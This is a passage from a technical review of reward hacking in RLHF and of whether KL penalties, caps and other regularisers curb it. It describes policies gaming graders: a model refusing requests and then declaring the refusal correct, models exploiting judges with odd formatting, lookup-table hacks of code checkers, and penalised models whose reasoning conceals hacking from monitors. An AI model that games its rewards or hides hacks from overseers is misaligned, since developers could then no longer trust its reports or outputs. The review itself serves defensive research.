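Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one to measure quality. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. They saw the same contrast when they trained a policy to attack a reward model directly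 with meaningless token sequences.

These results fit the theory, but the comparison didn't control for the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty coefficient at 1 for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. The higher-order penalties were therefore at least as large for any given policy, so part of their benefit may have come from restraining the policy more strongly.

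### Correlated proxies and the states an agent visits

Developers rarely know the whole distribution of a proxy's errors, but they may know how well its scores track quality on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy had. For a language model, the base policy is the reference policy. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw describes the base policy as the behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

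A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not prevent reward hacking on its own. In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.87 because the plain and good answers make up 99.9% of the reference policy's responses and the proxy scores both correctly. A policy that maximises the proxy with no penalty or cap still hacks every time.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus a term that grows with the distance from the base policy, and that a higher correlation permits a weaker restraint. A bound of this form follows from the chi-squared inequality. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and let c be the correlation. The proxy then splits into c times the true reward plus a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. Applying the inequality to the leftover part gives

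true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × √χ² ) / c

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 must raise the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. No improvement is guaranteed for the same policy if the correlation is 0.4.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the usual KL penalty, which compares the two policies' choices of action in each situation, with a penalty that compares their *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. The difference matters for agents that act over many steps. A car that steers slightly further left at every moment makes nearly the same choices as before, but soon reaches places where the original policy never went and where nobody checked the proxy. For a chatbot that answers a fixed set of prompts, the two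 comparisons are the same if the whole response counts as one action.

Occupancy measures are hard to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. They tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, on RLHF, and on a small gridworld. In all five, optimising the proxy alone broke its correlation with the true reward and left the true reward below the base policy's. Occupancy penalties achieved a higher true reward than action penalties, and in some environments they struggled to find any action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the coefficient than KL penalties and often achieved a higher true reward.

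*Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that the heavy-tail problem also affects a KL penalty on occupancy measures. Occupancy measures are the right quantity to compare, but KL divergence still barely penalises rare extremes.

### Hacks the reference policy already uses

Every bound above limits the change in error but does not remove the reference policy's errors. If the reference policy hacks 10% of the time, a ratio ceiling of 10 allows a new policy that hacks 100% of the time. That change is a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9, both of which are modest.

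This limit can be stated exactly for pass/fail rewards. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from the fact that the KL-penalised optimum keeps the reference policy's relative odds between responses with equal rewards. If a checker gives 1 to every answer it accepts, correct answers and accepted hacks have equal rewards. On each prompt, hacks therefore make up the same share of accepted answers at the optimum as under the reference policy.

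Suppose that on one prompt the reference policy fails the check 60% of the time, answers correctly 30%, and hacks 10%.

| Policy | Fails the check | Correct | Hack | Hacks among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 35.6% | 48.3% | 16.1% | 25% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | Under 0.01% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Training makes hacks more common overall, but only because it makes all accepted answers more common. A stronger KL penalty reduces hacks and correct answers together. Rényi penalties have the same limitation, since their optimal ratios also depend only on the reward. A ratio ceiling does no better and can leave the share of hacks undetermined. With a ceiling of 4, the policy can pass every time with any share of hacks from zero to 40%, and it earns the same reward across that range.

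Real training takes gradient steps on shared weights and may not end at this optimum. To study the difference, Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. The task had only 64 problems with 100 possible answers each, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of checker mistakes fixed.

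Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. After training without a KL penalty, they averaged 2.5% over ten runs when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, and 16% when all 64 accepted the same one. True accuracy was 97% and 84%, respectively. The results differ because the problems share weights. When a wrong answer earns no reward on most problems, the updates from those problems also make it less likely on the one problem that accepts it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

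The evidence for the reduction is stronger than the evidence for the increase. With one shared wrong answer, the final share of hacks ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs, and the median was slightly below the starting value. With the learning rate tripled, all ten runs ended above their starting value, by an average of 60 percentage points.

A KL penalty moved the results back towards the theoretical optimum, which in this case did harm. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a penalty of β = 0.3 returned the share of hacks to its starting value and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%. Hacks explain most of that loss, but with 13% of accepted answers wrong, accuracy could still have reached 87%, so the penalty must also have kept the policy from passing the check on some problems. The penalty helps only if the reference policy has a better mix of correct answers and hacks than training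 would reach without the penalty.

The experiment is very small, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers during supervised training, so the model never had to discover a hack. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can preserve hacking that training would otherwise have removed, but not how often this happens in large models.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

The guarantees so far assume that the reference policy behaves acceptably. But developers trust human behaviour, which the reference policy only imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a capable agent close to an imitator doesn't keep it close to the people being imitated.

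Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still an excellent model of people, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats. A policy that matches the imitator exactly also takes the action 1% of the time, so it has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

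Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such explanation is that people will act as they always have until some unprecedented event, then maximise the reward from then on. This fits all past data as well as the explanation that people will continue to act as before, so it gets less weight only because its program is longer. The extra length is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe.

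If the hypothesis takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives it about 2^−20 of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, or roughly one in a million. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward incurs a KL divergence of about 14 nats. That total stays the same however long the agent goes on maximising reward, and however safely people would have acted in its place. A lifetime KL limit would have to be below 14 nats to prevent this, and even a limit of 1 nat would let the agent follow the plan with a probability of almost 10%. A ratio ceiling that guarantees at most 1 nat would limit the plan's probability to about three in a million.

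More training data hardly raises the divergence budget that would be safe. Simple unprecedented events become rarer as data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe budget grows just as slowly.

Real language models only approximate this ideal imitator, and the argument also assumes that the agent can find a near-optimal plan. Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder form of the failure by training an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B. They report that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. The theorem requires near-optimal plans to be simple, and the experiment doesn't establish that they are in practice.

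Using a different divergence measure doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation, the amount of probability a policy moves, would be worse than limiting KL divergence, even with a perfect imitator. A total variation limit would allow a small probability of actions that people never take, whereas any such probability would make the KL divergence infinite. They propose changing the imitator instead, so that it requests help from a person when it is uncertain and gives no probability to actions it can't confirm a person would take. Nobody can yet run this imitator at a practical scale, because the exact version takes too much computation.

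### Hedging a bad proxy and repairing it

Limiting divergence doesn't change how the proxy ranks responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that this ranking can leave users far less satisfied than they could be, even when the policy stays close to the reference. The paper considers a single reward model fitted to comparisons from users who want different things. In the worst case, the average satisfaction under RLHF falls short of the best achievable within the same KL cap by a factor that grows exponentially with how sharply users' choices reflect their preferences. Tightening the cap doesn't fix this, because the reward model averages the users' comparisons in the wrong way and would do so even with unlimited data.

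Wang and colleagues regard KL control as a hedge, but object that it also suppresses useful improvement and distracts from the question of what to optimise. They instead treat the reward model as uncertain and look for a policy that would not fall far behind the best possible one under any plausible correction to the scores. In practice, this means adding a bonus to the reward during training. In their benchmark, the score from a held-out reward model peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

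Other methods correct the proxy with new data. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that a KL penalty can produce a good policy only if the reference policy is already good enough. They train a policy on the faulty reward and ask people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's. They use these comparisons to learn a correction that mainly lowers scores the original reward had set too high, then repeat the process. The comparisons can expose the hack even when the reference policy is mediocre. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons.

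A fix works best if it targets the errors that training will amplify. In another experiment with the multiplication model, Li and colleagues compared two fixes to the checker that removed the same number of mistakes. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted for every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that differed from problem to problem. After training at the lower learning rate, the first fix gave 99% accuracy and the second 91%. At the higher rate, the accuracy gap was 38 percentage points, although the checker's pass rate stayed above 97% in every case.

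## Does a KL penalty reduce reward hacking in experiments?

In some experiments, a KL penalty prevented a collapse in the true reward, while in others the policy hacked about as badly with the penalty as without it. Where the proxy was already reliable, the penalty sometimes made the model worse. The results differ partly because researchers make different comparisons. A penalised model may hack less than an unpenalised one after the same amount of training, yet be no better than an unpenalised model trained for less time.

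### The 2022 scaling laws

OpenAI's experiments with summaries had already shown the true reward rising and then falling, but human labels were too expensive to trace the whole curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. The policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations to follow instructions. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained using PPO without a KL penalty.

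Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward gained through reinforcement learning closely followed the formula

true gain = d × ( a − b × ln d )

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gain in true reward is largest at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far in d and 7.4 times as far in nats. With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.48 after 55 nats and returns to zero after 403 nats.

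Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so the true reward reached a higher peak, at a larger divergence. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

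The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one the proxy scores highest. Here the formula was d × (a − b × d). They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. One test question was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the proxy scored 0.23 and the gold model 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, which the proxy scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the gold score on this one was positive again at n = 30,000.

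The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several KL penalty coefficients. At any given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised run but not a measurably higher true reward. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner. The paper therefore compares the penalty to early stopping.

In the illustrative curve above, a penalty that holds the policy at 55 nats produces a true gain of 1.48, while an unpenalised policy that drifts to 403 nats gains nothing. The penalty prevents a great deal of reward hacking, but developers could get the same result by stopping the unpenalised run at 55 nats. Either way, they would need to know roughly where the true reward peaks.

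The penalty probably raised proxy reward at the same KL divergence because it removes policy drift that earns no reward. In these runs, true reward did not increase to match. The gap between proxy and true reward was always larger with a penalty, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments.

They added that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, and that they had mostly used PPO's defaults. They also noted that PPO already limits how much each update changes the policy, which makes total divergence grow much more slowly. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why.

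The finding is also limited because it uses divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place. Best-of-n sampling peaked and declined at far lower divergences than PPO did, so a given divergence doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of hacking. The paper warns against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. Comparing PPO runs with and without a penalty is safer, but the penalty also changes which responses account for the divergence.

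### Experiments in which a penalty helped

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty on three kinds of proxy reward in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without its usual division of advantages by their standard deviation.

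For general instructions, they trained reward models on comparisons made by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The same model judged how often the trained policy's responses beat a set of reference responses. For GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the proxy was either a program that checked the answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge that was given the correct answer. Both maths proxies also gave points for using the requested format. The table shows win rates for the instructions and the percentage of correct answers for maths. Its last column is for the researchers' own alternative to the penalty, which a later subsection explains.

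| Proxy reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, instructions | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model, instructions | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, instructions | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Judge model, maths | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge model, maths | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
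| Answer check, maths | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer check, maths | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The penalty had its largest effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the judge. Without a penalty, the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The same policy reached 72.9% when a program checked the answers, so the judge caused the failure, not the training method. With a penalty, the policy trained against the judge reached 55.5%, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between 1.9% and 72.9%.

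For the smaller policy, the penalty recovered only about a ninth of the loss. This 3.5-point gain could also be due to chance, because the standard deviation across random seeds was 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. Ackermann and colleagues ran three seeds for each 0.5-billion-parameter maths result. They report no standard deviation for the larger policy, but a difference of more than 50 points is unlikely to be noise.

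These maths results compare policies at the end of training. In the smaller policy's unpenalised run, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have avoided much of the damage, so the results are compatible with the view that a penalty acts like early stopping.

The instruction results are harder to reconcile with the view that a penalty only stops the policy at a better point. The researchers stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, including the runs without a penalty. If that view were right, this should have removed most of the penalty's advantage, but the penalised policies still won 4 to 9 percentage points more of their comparisons.

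The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers tried two to five values of β for each model size and kept the best, whereas an unpenalised run has no β to tune, so some of the penalty's advantage may come from having more attempts. GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgements, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's mistakes would look better than it was.

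When a program checked the answers, the penalty reduced the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. The larger policy lost only half a percentage point. The smaller policy had to change more because it started with 3% of its answers correct.

The size of the penalty alone doesn't explain the loss. Moving from 3% correct to 52% requires a divergence of only about 1.1 nats if nothing else about the responses changes. At the β of 0.05 used here, that subtracts 0.06 points from the reward, while a correct answer adds 2. The penalty should therefore have made little difference to the best possible policy. It probably slowed training, or penalised changes in wording that accompanied the better answers. The researchers carried this β over from their other experiments without tuning it, so a smaller value might have reduced the loss.

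### A judge that the penalty didn't protect

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit. Their design resembles that of the 2022 scaling laws, with newer and larger models. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b provided the gold scores, from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores. They then used these smaller judges to provide the reward for training three policies.

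When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, every policy trained against it ended up hacking severely. Most eventually received the highest possible score from that judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, as larger reward models had in 2022, but they didn't prevent the decline.

The researchers then added a KL penalty when training Llama-3.1-8B against their largest judge. They tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and in every case the policy hacked in much the same way as it had without a penalty.

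They describe this as consistent with the 2022 result, but it is a more serious failure. In 2022, the penalty didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence, but a strong enough penalty stopped the policy from drifting further. In the judge experiments, none of the four penalties stopped the policy before its gold score collapsed. The test covered only one policy and one judge, so a larger coefficient or a different judge might have given a different result.

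The judge looked reliable before policy training began. Its agreement with the gold model was 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, up from 41.7 before the researchers trained it for the task. Giving the judge a list of criteria for each prompt raised agreement to 89.7, but policies still learned to hack it. Agreement on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a judge will be once training pushes a policy to exploit its mistakes.

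The same project also shows that such measures of true reward can be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring, the policies' gold scores kept rising, which would normally count as success. But the researchers read 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused the request and then declared the refusal correct. The gold model gave such responses high scores even after the researchers added a warning about the tactic to its instructions. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of several much stronger models.

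A policy can therefore hack the measure of true reward along with the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had warned that its formulas might break down once policies could actively manipulate their graders. The runs with reasoning judges had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether a penalty would have prevented the refusals.

### Why the results disagree

The main experiments differ in several ways at once.

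| Experiment | Proxy reward | Measure of true reward | β | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Reward model, 1.2B | Reward model, 6B | Several values | No gain at equal divergence |
| Ackermann and colleagues, instructions | Reward models | GPT-4.1 nano | Best of 2 to 5 values | Gain of 4 to 9 points |
| Ackermann and colleagues, maths | Judge model, 1.5B | Correct answers | 0.05 | Gain of 4 and 54 points |
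| Ackermann and colleagues, maths | Answer check | Correct answers | 0.05 | Loss of 8 and 0.5 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Judge model, 14B | gpt-oss-120b | 0.001 to 0.1 | No clear effect |

**The reliability of the proxy** explains why the penalty helped with a judge and hurt with an answer check. The two sets of maths runs used the same problems, policies and penalty, and differed mainly in how answers were graded. A penalty always restrains learning, which helps only if some of what the policy would otherwise have learned is harmful. But reliability doesn't explain why the penalty failed with the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was clearly hackable, so there was plenty of hacking for a penalty to prevent.

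The values of β don't by themselves explain the difference in results either. The coefficients that helped with instructions came from a range of 0.03 to 0.15, which overlaps with the values that failed. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Liu and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its scores. That standard deviation shrinks as a policy approaches the top score, so the penalty would weaken relative to the reward just as the policy was perfecting its hack. Ackermann and colleagues' version of GRPO leaves out this division.

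A large enough β would have prevented the hacking by keeping the policy from changing at all. Testing four values on one judge isn't enough to determine whether some value prevents hacking and still allows worthwhile improvement.

**The length of training** may matter more. At small values of β, even the optimal policy hacks if the proxy rewards hacking enough. When such a small penalty works, it probably just slows the policy's progress towards the hack. If so, longer training would undo the benefit. The judge experiments ran for up to 1,200 steps, with each batch split into four smaller ones for the updates. The instruction experiments ran for 500 or 1,000 gradient steps and stopped early, although their learning rate was at least three times as high. The difference in length fits the results, but nobody varied length alone.

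**The form of the penalty** may also have weakened its effect. The 2022 experiments put the penalty in the reward, while the two later projects put it in the loss. If the later projects used GRPO's usual estimator, k3, their penalty was much weaker against new hacks than the intended one would have been. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ackermann and colleagues also put their penalty in the loss, and it still helped.

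Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 result comes from differences in what was compared. The 2022 researchers compared runs at equal divergence to see whether a penalty improves the trade-off between drift and true reward. The later experiments compared finished or early-stopped policies, whatever their divergence. Both comparisons are useful. A penalty that merely slows the policy's change may help a developer who can't measure the true reward during training, and so can't tell when to stop, but it offers less to one who can measure it.

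The type of hack probably matters as well. The policy that fooled the maths judge used masses of brackets and invented formatting tags. An untrained model would hardly ever write such text, so the penalty for it is large. The penalty is much smaller for a hack made of ordinary sentences. If the reference policy already hacks, a penalty can even preserve the hack, as it did in the multiplication experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*.

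### Moving the reference policy

Experiments with *reference resets* suggest that letting a policy move further from the starting model does not make reward hacking worse, which would count against distance being the cause. This method periodically replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy, which resets the penalty to zero.

Resetting the reference model loosens the limit on total drift. If each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after the first stage is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). That policy becomes the reference for the second stage, which multiplies it by exp(r/β) again and gives π_ref × exp(2r/β). After i stages, the policy is the same as after one stage with a penalty of β/i towards the original model. For example, six stages at β = 0.3 give the same policy as one stage at β = 0.05.

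Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with an ordinary penalty on summarising Reddit posts, and measured the true reward with a stronger reward model. The table shows how often that model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
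| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker penalty doesn't fully explain the advantage of 8 to 16 points for three of the four models. With Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. A schedule that kept the original reference policy and lowered the penalty to β/i at stage i did better than a fixed β, but it didn't match the resets either. The schedule and the resets have the same optimum in theory, so the difference between them must come from the path that training takes.

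One hypothesis is that resets lead the policy to weights where small changes barely alter the proxy reward. After each reset, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The next stage therefore started from a policy whose responses the reward model could score more accurately.

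That evidence is a correlation within one kind of run. Resets also need many more gradient steps, so their effect is hard to separate from that of longer training. The benefit didn't carry over to the instruction task, where resets gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for the three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference. Even so, the summarisation results show that a policy can have fewer restrictions on its total drift and still earn a higher true reward.

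### Avoiding unreliable rewards instead of distance

*Gradient regularisation* applies the same idea directly and does without a reference policy. The program maximises

average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot. Suppose the policy could gain one point of reward by moving its weights a distance of 1 in one direction or 0.1 in another. The slopes are 1 and 10. The penalty is γ times the squared slope, so with γ = 0.01 it is 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second, which cancels the whole gain. The method therefore steers training away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit on such peaks, because a reward model's mistakes tend to affect one odd type of response but not similar ones.

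Calculating this penalty exactly would be expensive, so the program approximates it:

1. It computes the gradient for a batch of responses.
2. It shifts the weights slightly along that gradient and computes a second gradient from the same responses.
3. It uses the difference between the two gradients, scaled by γ, to correct the first one.
4. It returns the weights to where they were and applies the corrected update.

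On the researchers' hardware, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time was about 1% of a training step.

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all seven rows of the earlier results table. With the hackable maths judge, it raised accuracy from 55.5% to 67.8% for the larger policy and from 24.2% to 41.0% for the smaller one. It also beat using no penalty when a program checked the answers, so it avoided the KL penalty's main drawback. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment from scratch with new reward models, the advantage was greatest with the least accurate reward model. With the most accurate one, reference resets did slightly better.

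In the maths experiments, the researchers tried two learning rates for both gradient regularisation and unpenalised training, and the higher one worked better for gradient regularisation. They didn't tune β there, so the comparison may be unfair to the KL penalty. The tuned instruction experiments are a better test, and they show smaller gains of 1.6 to 6.4 points.

The theory behind gradient regularisation is also incomplete. It assumes that responses vary continuously and that similar responses have similar true rewards, which is doubtful for maths, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. The method also offers no protection against a broad region of responses that the proxy overrates. A reward model that generally prefers long answers could create such a region, and gradient regularisation might then make the hacking worse.

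The researchers also count it as reward hacking that a model trained on harder maths problems became more accurate on easy questions but less accurate on hard ones. Gradient regularisation reduced the effect, and overall accuracy was 57.6% with it and 54.8% without. But the proxy was an answer check, and more correct answers are a real improvement, so this looks more like uneven learning than hacking.

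Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that reward hacking often happens because the reward model gets the sign of a response's advantage wrong, so that training reinforces a response it should have discouraged.

A KL penalty in the reward can correct an advantage that has the wrong sign, but only by penalizing unusual text. If a hack has a proxy advantage of 0.5 and β is 0.05, its log ratio must exceed the group's average by more than 10 nats before the penalty turns the advantage negative. A good response that is equally unusual receives the same penalty. The penalty uses no information about which scores are wrong, so any safety it provides comes with some loss of learning.

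Ono and colleagues instead estimate how easily each sign could flip. A reward model usually ends in a layer that multiplies a list of features by a list of weights to produce the score. They calculate the smallest change in those weights that would reverse the sign of a response's advantage:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group's average

Each response's advantage is then multiplied by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of error the developers want to guard against. If two responses each have an advantage of 0.5 but are at distances of 1 and 5 from the average, their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps 80% of its advantage and the second has no effect on the update. If a response's radius is below ε, the multiplier is negative and the response's effect on the update is reversed.

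On summarisation and instruction tasks, this method achieved a better win rate in most cases than alternatives including standard training and methods that combine several reward models. It needs no extra reward models and no access to the data used to train the existing one. But it accounts only for errors in the final layer, so it can miss a mistake in the features. If the reward model confidently scores length as quality, the sign may be wrong even when the radius is large.

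### Hacking in code tasks

Most of these experiments used short answers and small models. Programming tasks are closer to what developers now use to train their most capable systems, and they give a policy more ways to pass a check without doing the work. In June 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a preliminary post on training models on such tasks. The models learned to hack both with and without a KL penalty, but their written reasoning reflected the hacking less with the penalty.

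The formula for the optimum suggests one possible reason. The penalty covers every token a model writes, including its reasoning. Suppose the reference policy openly plans a hack and carries it out in 1 of every 100,000 responses, and carries out the same hack after ordinary-looking reasoning in 1 of every 10,000. Both kinds of response earn the same reward, so the penalised optimum keeps their ratio at 1 to 10, however common the hack becomes. Only about 9% of the hacks would then come with reasoning that mentions them. Without a penalty, training could make open planning much more common if it helps the hack succeed.

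If this effect is general, a penalty too weak to prevent hacking could make the hacking harder to detect, because developers often check for cheating by reading a model's reasoning. They could apply the penalty only to the final answer, but the reasoning could then drift in other ways.

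## Do hard caps reduce reward hacking in experiments?

Capping each update has not been enough to prevent reward hacking. Most of the runs in the previous section that ended in hacking used PPO or GRPO, which normally clip every update. The evidence about caps on total drift is indirect. The closest experiments limit the proxy reward, limit what kind of text the policy may write, or replace the cap with a second penalty.

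### Stricter caps, tested on accurate rewards

In the 2022 scaling-law experiments, PPO's limit on each update seemed to reduce over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. Tighter per-update caps might do more, but the results for them come from tests that could hardly have detected hacking. The gains reported for TROLL and BandPO were on maths and programming problems with automatic checks. In the two RLHF runs by Qi and colleagues, the reported gain was a faster rise in the reward model's own score.

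*A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used maths problems with verified answers. Its method blocks an update when ρ − 1 − ln ρ passes a threshold, where ρ is the probability ratio between the new policy and the previous one. This is the k3 formula, applied to the size of one update instead of total drift. The effect is to clip ρ with unequal limits. For example, a threshold that sets the lower limit at 0.8 sets the upper one at 1.23. Training was more stable, and the model more accurate, than with GRPO's usual clipping. None of these results shows what happens to the true reward when the policy can exploit the proxy.

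### Clipping under a noisy checker

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a theoretical reason to expect little protection from clipping. They model a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones, and summarise its quality in one number:

J = share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer to a prompt, GRPO changes the probability p of the wrong answer at a rate of

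−η × J × [p(1 − p)]² / σ

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the wrong answer takes over if J is below zero. If J is above zero, the wrong answer dies out, and noise only slows this down.

Clipping does not appear in the formula because small updates keep the probability ratios close to 1, perhaps between 0.98 and 1.02, so they never reach clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping contributes only terms proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate halves the main effect but quarters the contribution of clipping. Their result holds only if the steps are much smaller than the clipping interval. In real runs, ratios often leave the interval, and clipping could then change the course of training.

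To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, using GRPO with clipping and no KL penalty. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random and ran each condition five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
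| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Clipping did not prevent the collapse in the last row. The experiment had no run without clipping, so it can't show whether clipping delayed the collapse. The software also scored over-long responses as zero, which may have made the collapse worse.

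Random errors are a mild test because a policy can't learn to exploit them, whereas a real loophole works every time. Suppose a checker passes 90% of right answers and rejects all wrong ones except lookup tables, which it always passes. While such tables are rare, J is about 0.9, which looks safe. But a table gets an average reward of 1 and a right answer only 0.9, so long training eventually favours tables. Once nearly all wrong answers are tables, the checker passes nearly all of them, and J falls to about −0.1. Developers who measured J only on the starting model's responses would miss this drop.

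A KL penalty, unlike clipping, does change where training ends in this model. It pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's share of wrong answers, p_ref, and the two forces balance when

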